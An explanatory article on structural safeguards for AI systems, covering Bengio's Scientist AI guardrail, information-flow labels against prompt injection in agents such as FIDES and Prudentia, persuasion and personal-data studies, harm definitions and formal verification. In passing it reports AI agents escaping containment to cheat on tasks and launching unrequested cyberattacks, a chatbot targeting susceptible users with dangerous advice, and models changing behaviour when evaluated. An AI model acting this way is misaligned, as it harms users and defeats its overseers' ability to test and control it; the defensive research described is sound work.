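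But errors in neural networks are rarely independent. A network that had wrongly learned that agreeing with users is harmless might make most of those 10,000 errors for that reason. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede that dangerous networks could be much more common if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the training penalty. They reply that a false belief of this kind would conflict with the rest of the data, so training would penalise it. This is plausible for a belief that affects many predictions, but less so for one that matters only in rare conversations.

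R is also hard to measure. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate R in the most accurate bands by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The paper also gives a simpler guarantee, again at the optimum, that does not rely on these assumptions. The system is safe if training brings the predictor close enough to the posterior and the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior.

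### Agents built on the predictor

Many customers want AI that acts. A short program could turn the predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carrying out the one most likely to succeed. A comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the same design, gives the example of a chess model that rates moves. The model is a classifier, and it becomes a player once someone plays its highest-rated move.

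*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique that predates the formal safety case, argues that even plain answers could reintroduce goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in code that people can read, and that the guardrail would check each action. Readable code does make the goals easier to find. But a program that searches hard for high-scoring actions will tend to find ones that the guardrail wrongly passes, a danger Bengio acknowledged in the interview. He plans to use one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and to train it not to exploit areas where its judgements of harm are uncertain. The 2026 paper leaves such agents to future work. It also warns that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure that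 the design is meant to exclude.

According to the same critique, a system that can't experiment will fall behind those that can, because passive data often don't show what causes what. One reply in the comments is that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio adds that the predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and that a separate agent could choose informative experiments under the guardrail's supervision.

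### Cost and timing

Wiblin, the interviewer, reports critics' concern that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), while Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio replies that the design can use the same kinds of network and much the same data as present models, so training it shouldn't cost much more. A company that used it to monitor an equally capable agent would need roughly twice the computing power, though Bengio thinks a monitor that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller.

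Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Bengio still thinks an adapted model could serve as a useful guardrail while the full version is developed. The need is already pressing, as Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

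LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it will train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it will adapt larger existing models and track whether deception falls as training continues. In both, it also has to show that the models stay capable, but in early work most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

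## Withholding information from the agent

The barriers in the last two sections reduce what an AI system gains by influencing people. A designer can also limit what the system knows about them. A sales chatbot that never learns a customer's age cannot use one pitch on pensioners and another on students, although it can still mislead both groups in the same way.

Withholding information from the agent is a case of noninterference, the rule that secret inputs make no difference to visible outputs. But often some part of the system needs the secret. An online pharmacy's assistant has to know a customer's age to check a dose, but the pharmacy may not want age to affect which products the assistant recommends. The designer then has to give the system the data and control where it goes.

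### Labels and repeated runs

One method attaches a label to every piece of data and gives anything computed from it a label at least as strict. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI agents. Its labels can list who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code compares the label with the list of recipients.

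Labels that follow only copied data don't capture every way a secret can affect output. Suppose the pharmacy's program shows advert A to customers over 65 and advert B to everyone else. Neither advert contains the customer's age, so neither gets a secret label, yet age determines which one appears. The program must therefore also label whatever depends on that choice. With a language model, nobody can trace exactly which inputs affected which words. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read, so a single secret document makes all the model's later output secret.

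*Secure multi-execution* needs no tracking. As Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees*, describe it, the method runs the program once for each level of secrecy and replaces any input above that level with a default value. The pharmacy would run its assistant twice, once with the customer's real age and once with a default of 40. It would take the dose check from the first run and the recommendations from the second. If P(h, l) is the recommendation for a secret age h and other inputs l, the customer sees

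P(40, l),

which doesn't contain h and so cannot depend on it.

Group averaging, the method that made a finished model ignore the order of applicants, also wraps a program that lacks the desired property and runs it on altered inputs. To remove the influence of age, the pharmacy would run the assistant with every possible age and average the scores it gave each product. For ages 18 to 97 that takes 80 runs, while the default takes one. Averaging leads to recommendations that are a compromise between the ages, whereas with the default everybody is recommended what would suit a 40-year-old. Both guarantees hold for all weights, but only for the input that the wrapper replaces.

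### How much persuasion depends on personal data

Hiding personal data prevents manipulation only as far as the manipulation relies on that data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online, each against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

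The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it. Against GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The value of a barrier that withholds the data depends on how much more persuasive GPT-4 is with the data than without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 fixed a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment was too small to establish whether the data helped.

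*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that personal data made language models only slightly more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models that argued for positions on 707 political issues. Without personal data, a conversation moved people's opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

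Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of using the data. In the simplest, they told the model what the person thought about the issue and why. In the most elaborate, they trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for someone with that person's opinions, age, gender, party and other characteristics. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Prompting a model to offer facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

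On these figures, hiding the personal data would remove about a twentieth of the effect. It also wouldn't stop the models from misleading people. The training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Smaller studies give mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, found that fitting a message to someone's interests and background made it less persuasive, as did a warm tone. Messages that combined the two were more persuasive than their separate effects would predict.

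A single conversation can't show whether effects build up over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they shared. Five days is short compared with the years someone might use an assistant.

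All these comparisons probably understate the effect of a complete barrier, because a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the user types. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fixed 200-word messages, which can't adapt. A fixed message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. So even a barrier that hid the user's replies would have left about two thirds of the effect.

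Withholding information could also stop an agent from targeting a few susceptible people, even if it hardly reduced persuasion on average. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained targeted the 2% of simulated users who rewarded dangerous advice. If it had been unable to recognise them, it would have had to give everyone the same advice, and the other 98% would have rated the dangerous advice badly. But to prevent such targeting, the designer would have to hide every sign of who was susceptible, including those in the users' own messages.

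### What ordinary text gives away

Hiding a user's personal details from a model does little if the model can infer them from what the user writes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

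The researchers compared the guesses with labels they had assigned themselves after reading the comments, because they had no official record of the users' attributes. They counted only the labels they were fairly sure of, and they chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 nearly matched a careful human reader on revealing text, at about a hundredth of the cost.

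Removing the obvious clues helped only partly. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates, numbers and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool was meant to hide, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% where the answer had been easiest to find, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% where finding it took some reasoning.

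Conversations with chatbots reveal personal information too. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations. Its first guesses about demographic and economic attributes were right 80.4% of the time.

An assistant that remembers past conversations can draw more information out of its users. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a US census survey, who talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. In one exchange, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which also goes into the record. An assistant that could consult its memory gave better answers than one that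 couldn't, but by the later sessions its records also revealed more about the users.

Users couldn't easily protect themselves by staying silent. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss the subject more often than others, and a refusal made the model more likely to guess that a user was uninsured. Strict filtering of what users said reduced the leakage but lost most of the improvement in the answers. Instructing the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes worked better, reducing leakage to about the level without memory while keeping most of the improvement. But the records still revealed a good deal, and this approach isn't a structural guarantee because it depends on the model following the instruction.

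Noninterference guarantees only that the hidden age field in the database doesn't affect how the model responds. It compares customers of different ages who type exactly the same words. Real customers of different ages tend to type different words, and the model may respond to those differences, just as a hiring model can respond to career breaks when it isn't given an applicant's gender.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

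Text can also manipulate an agent. An assistant that handles someone's email reads messages from strangers, and one of these may contain instructions meant to redirect it, a problem known as *prompt injection*. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

The same labelling method can provide a guarantee if the labels record whether data is trustworthy as well as whether it is secret. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES on this principle. It works as follows:

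1. When a tool returns data, such as the text of an email, the program labels each part as trusted or untrusted.
2. The *planner*, the language model that chooses the agent's actions, doesn't receive the untrusted parts. The program stores them in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner can pass a variable to a tool. It can also have a second language model, which has no access to tools, process the contents and store the result in a new untrusted variable.
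4. The planner can open a variable and read it, but from then on the program treats the planner's decisions as untrusted.
5. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows an action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it was trusted. For actions that send data out, the rule may instead require that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

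Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to Ben. The planner fetches the emails as variables, has the second model write the summary, and sends the resulting variable to Ben without reading it. Nothing in the emails can change the recipient or add another action.

Other tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails, such as whether any of them asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues propose restricting the second model's answer to yes or no. The designer can then let the answer influence the calendar, since a yes or no can't carry instructions.

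FIDES's guarantee about actions holds whatever the language models have learned, provided that the labels and rules are right. It depends on assumptions about who could have written each piece of data. The guarantee limits which data can affect which actions, but the permitted influence may still be harmful. A stranger's email can't redirect the summary, but it can make the summary misleading, and Ben may act on it. The designer could also let the agent send only messages whose contents are trusted, but then it couldn't send summaries of strangers' emails.

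For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. It means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider can observe. But the secret may still affect which sequence the agent chooses. If an agent reads a diagnosis and then books either a cancer clinic or a physiotherapist, someone who can see the bookings learns something about the diagnosis. Noninterference would practically forbid the agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

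### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o as the planner, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, by the researchers' own count. The benchmark's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to scoring errors, actions that the rules allowed, or changes to a text that didn't alter the agent's actions. The last two are examples of permitted influence.

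The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average success across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised the average to 50%. The ordinary agent did better in travel because the rules still allowed many travel tools after it had read untrusted text.

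Some of the failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of the restrictions. Many agents ask a person to approve every action with serious consequences. An agent that checks labels has to ask only when an action would break a rule, so a fair comparison should count how many approvals each agent needs.

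They also built an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the rules and often breaks them needlessly. Prudentia's planner receives the rules and labels, and has to explain why it needs to open a variable and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to *endorse* data, which makes the data trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

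The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column is the total number of approvals and endorsements in the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every serious action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
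| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Planning around the rules therefore recovered most of the lost autonomy, but it needed a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, and FIDES completed 50.3%. Prudentia also cost about four to ten times as much per task as the ordinary agent with label checks, though never more than about six US cents on average. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce this cost.

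Their security results assume that the user rejects any harmful action that an attacker has prompted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive many requests start approving them without reading carefully, so fewer requests should help. But each endorsement matters more than a single approval, because a hostile email that the user endorses by mistake can influence every later action in the task. A user who approves actions one at a time still has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

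## What must still be specified or learned

A shield can keep a robot off occupied cells only if it has information about which cells are occupied. A sensor and a short program may be enough for a rule against collisions. But a rule against harm needs a test for harm, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm in ordinary emails, purchases or medical advice. Designers therefore usually train a classifier on labelled examples, so the rule's guarantee depends on what the classifier has learned.

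### Errors in a learned detector

Suppose an AI agent attempts 50,000 forbidden actions in a year, and a shield blocks every action that its detector flags. If the detector misses one forbidden action in a thousand, about 50 get through (50,000 × 0.001), even if the proof that the shield blocks flagged actions is flawless.

Even that miss rate is hard to establish. To be 95% sure that a detector misses no more than one breach in a thousand, a designer would have to test it on about 3,000 breaches and find no misses. The result would apply only to breaches like those in the test.

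The shield can also block many harmless actions. Suppose the agent takes 10 million actions in the year, including the 50,000 breaches, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The shield then blocks 99,500 harmless actions and 49,950 breaches, so about two thirds of the actions it blocks are harmless.

If a second detector's errors were independent of the first one's, only one breach in a million would get past both. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss similar things. An agent that comes across one wording that passes can also reuse it, which could raise the number of breaches far above 50.

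Any detector that checks one item at a time will miss some harms. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each harmful task, the user's instruction and every page the agent reads are harmless on their own, but facts from different pages together make the action harmful. For example, one page might mention that a colleague is allergic to nuts, and another might list almond flour in the cake the agent is about to order for them. Each harmful task has a safe version that differs by one fact, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. The test counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge it so, which leaves the definition of harm to that reader.

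### Comparing an action with a default

A formal definition of harm would let a program calculate harm instead of relying on a reader. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If U is how well off the person is, the expected harm of an action is the average of

max(0, U under the default − U under the action).

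The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients recover.

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

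With "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. This agrees with doctors' preference for treatment 1, which recovery rates alone can't explain. An agent that maximises U minus some multiple of the harm will choose treatment 1 too.

In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but reduced the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

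Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1 is a simpler way to try to get the same preference, but it would push the agent towards treatment 1 even if a new strain of the disease made that treatment the lethal one. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for any objective that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome, as reward models learned from human ratings do. If the outcome matters enough to the person compared with the choice of action, some change in the environment makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

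Calculating the harm requires a causal model of who would have survived untreated. A clinical trial can't supply this, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. In the example, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones would survive in a trial of either drug. Those figures are compatible with a harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the trial couldn't distinguish the two treatments.

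The choice of default is disputed. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the illness. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that the natural default here is prescribing the standard drug, so the doctor's action counts as harmless even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison, and that someone asking whether the drug did harm should compare it with no treatment. That comparison gives the right answer, but the person asking has to know to make it.

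Changing the baseline between comparisons can cause further problems. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from worst to best.

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| 2. Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
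| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | | |
| 5. Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6. Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

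Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by average utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But that definition can't distinguish the two treatments with equal recovery rates. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action can be better on average and still leave a large share of people worse off. Using the same default for every comparison would also prevent circular rankings, since each option would then have a single number for its harm.

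### Asking what an action caused

Beckers and colleagues set a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition handles a case that a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise gets wrong. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off, but the heart attack surely harmed him. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

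A similar case involves an autonomous military drone that bombs a refugee camp rebels were about to destroy anyway. If we judged harm only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the bombing, we would conclude that the drone had harmed nobody.

Holding facts fixed gives a more doubtful answer in a case that Richens and colleagues devised in reply. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank has a duty to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The first sharpshooter didn't fire, and the definition allows that fact to stay fixed when we imagine the officer attempting the rescue. The soldier then survives, so under the definition the officer harmed him by staying put. Richens and colleagues find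 this wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Their own definition also has to restrict which causal paths count to handle Batman's heart attack, and they leave the user to choose that restriction.

The default level also depends on local custom. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues point out that the two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so only the default can explain the difference.

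People may also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car meets a stationary car on a highway and swerves into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer's model contains only those two options, because the car gives drivers ten seconds to take over and the crash was eight seconds away. Under that model, the swerve harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that third option and assumes Bob is right about his driving, the harm is much harder to justify. The definition can show that the two sides disagree about the model, but it can't determine which model is right.

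A designer who uses either definition must therefore supply a causal model, a measure of how well off people are, and a default. Disagreements about harm are mainly about these three things.

### Honesty as a test case

A system's structure can remove one reason for it to mislead people. If training never rewards a system for the effects of its answers, it never rewards the system for deceiving anyone. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would be trained this way.

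A true sentence can still mislead. Suppose someone viewing a flat asks whether it has damp, and the landlord, who knows that it does, replies that the walls were painted last month. The reply is true, and it would be a good answer to a question about recent work on the flat. It misleads here because of what the viewer asked, what the landlord knows, and what the viewer will infer.

A rule against lying doesn't cover the landlord's reply. Drechsler and Plump's sample list defines truthfulness as not deliberately communicating something one believes to be false. Their program checks this by reading a single yes-or-no entry, which would be "no" for the reply. A separate rule against distorting people's judgement might cover it, but something else would first have to recognise the distortion.

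A definition of misleading needs to include what the speaker knew, as well as whether the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth. If only the listener's beliefs counted, a reply that lowered a viewer's estimate of the chance of damp from 40% to 20% would be misleading when damp was present. But so would a doctor's honest and accurate report of a negative test result to a patient who was ill without either of them knowing it. A program applying the fuller definition therefore needs a model of both the speaker's mind and the listener's.

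The shield that Sahbane and colleagues used against deception could check every situation in a small game, but nobody can list every situation in ordinary conversation. Dickson (2024) observes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even an authentic photograph can mislead out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know in advance who will see a reply or how they will use it.

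### Guarantees that fail to combine

Two components can each satisfy their own guarantee while the combined system violates one of them. Suppose a hiring model's choice does not depend on the order of applicants, and a shield blocks the choice of any applicant without the required licence. If the shield replaces a blocked choice with the first licensed applicant in the list, the system's final choice can depend on the order.

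| Order of the list | Model's choice | Shield's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cem | Cem (no licence) | Ana |
| Ben, Ana, Cem | Cem (no licence) | Ben |

The model is symmetric, and the shield blocks every unlicensed applicant. But whether Ana or Ben gets the job depends only on the order of the list.

The combination stays symmetric if the shield is symmetric too. Write g(x, a) for the shield's output when the applicants' data are x and the model chooses a. Then g must satisfy

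g(σx, σa) = σg(x, a)

for every reordering σ. Falling back on the licensed applicant with the model's highest score would meet this condition, with a lottery to break ties.

Making a controller symmetric can also make it unsafe. Suppose a robot's controller avoids a person straight ahead by steering 20 degrees left, and a shield has approved this. A designer who wants the robot to treat left and right alike then averages the controller's output over the scene and its mirror image. In the mirror image, the controller again steers 20 degrees left, which becomes 20 degrees right when the program reverses the reflection. The average is straight ahead, into the person. Checking the averaged action with the shield would prevent the collision, but then the shield must also choose its replacement action symmetrically.

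A guarantee about one agent does not cover a group of agents. If a shield limits each agent to transfers of $1,000 a day, 50 agents can still move $50,000 a day. Only a check on the total would detect the problem, because each agent has kept to its limit.

Testing agents one at a time has a similar limitation, because an agent that never cheats alone might copy a teammate that gets away with cheating. A shield on each agent would still block whatever its rule covered, but not forms of cheating that its detector failed to recognise.

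### The case for proofs, and its critics

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing AI safety on proof as far as possible. They argue that an AI system's alignment with human values may fade as the system develops, while its ability to reason can only improve. They start from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that any rational agent with purposes must respect other agents' rights to freedom and wellbeing, or else contradict itself. Other researchers have checked a formal version of Gewirth's argument by computer. The proposal is largely a research plan. A system that accepted Gewirth's principle would still have to recognise what reduces someone's freedom or wellbeing.

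The best-known programme of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the model is accurate.

Dickson doubts that such guarantees can cover the most serious dangers, because proofs are about symbols and the physical world doesn't come with a complete set of rules. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software has accounted for about a fifth of the failure risk. If verification had prevented every software failure and nothing else had changed, about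 40% of missions would still have failed.

Proofs about biology are even harder. Dickson thinks that proving no DNA sequence from a synthesis machine could hurt anyone would require simulating human bodies for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how buyers would know that their machine is the one described in the proof.

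A reader commenting on Dickson's article objects that he attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. One of the proposals' examples is a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which can be checked without simulating a body. But the list then replaces the test for harm, and someone has to keep it complete, because a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought to list would pass.

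Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but to be of little use for modelling and specification until it far surpassed human experts. AI's rapid progress since then has changed the programme's main public effort, *Safeguarded AI*, which the British research agency ARIA funds with £59 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director of Safeguarded AI, explains why it dropped a plan to fund specialised machine-learning work. Leading models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

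Nora Ammann, who has since become director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that the programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for building and checking proofs. The original aim was to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the system to be verified is itself code. There is good evidence that this can work. In an earlier American military programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

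Ammann expects the specification to become more important as proofs become easier to produce, because that is where any remaining mistakes will matter most. One kind of specification in the plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This again requires a definition of harm and makes inaction the default, which would be wrong for a doctor with a dying patient. The programme is therefore also funding research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

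In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says this cannot replace other work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built only such software, and gave up generally capable AI, could not compete. Ammann says that how much AI can contribute to the proofs still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. She leaves open whether present alignment methods will keep working as models improve.

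### The case for learned character

Anthropic takes the opposite approach in its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and why. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, but says that they don't cover every situation. The section on honesty shows the advantage of this approach. Anthropic asks Claude not to create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis, and this applies to the landlord's reply without anyone having to define "misleading" for a program.

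Anthropic also worries that a model may learn unintended lessons from a rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. But the model has to learn these too, so the constitution alone provides no structural guarantee that the model will obey them.

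Learned values may also fail after training. Drechsler and Plump cite research showing that hostile prompts can bypass a model's restrictions and that further training can unintentionally weaken its safety. They build on a proposal to teach a model values from the start of training instead of adding them later, but point out that this alone does not show how to check what the model has learned.

Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A developer therefore can't be sure from a good test result how a model will behave in situations the test left out.

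Learned detectors have the same weakness, though a developer can test a detector separately and train it without rewarding it for completing the agent's task. Combining better values with a detector could reduce harm much further than either alone. If better values cut the agent's 50,000 attempted breaches by 99%, a detector that missed one in a thousand would let through about one breach every two years. This assumes that the detector catches the remaining attempts as reliably as it caught the others. It may well be less reliable, because the harmful actions that an agent with good values still attempts will mostly be ones it has mistaken for harmless, and a detector trained on similar data may make the same mistake.
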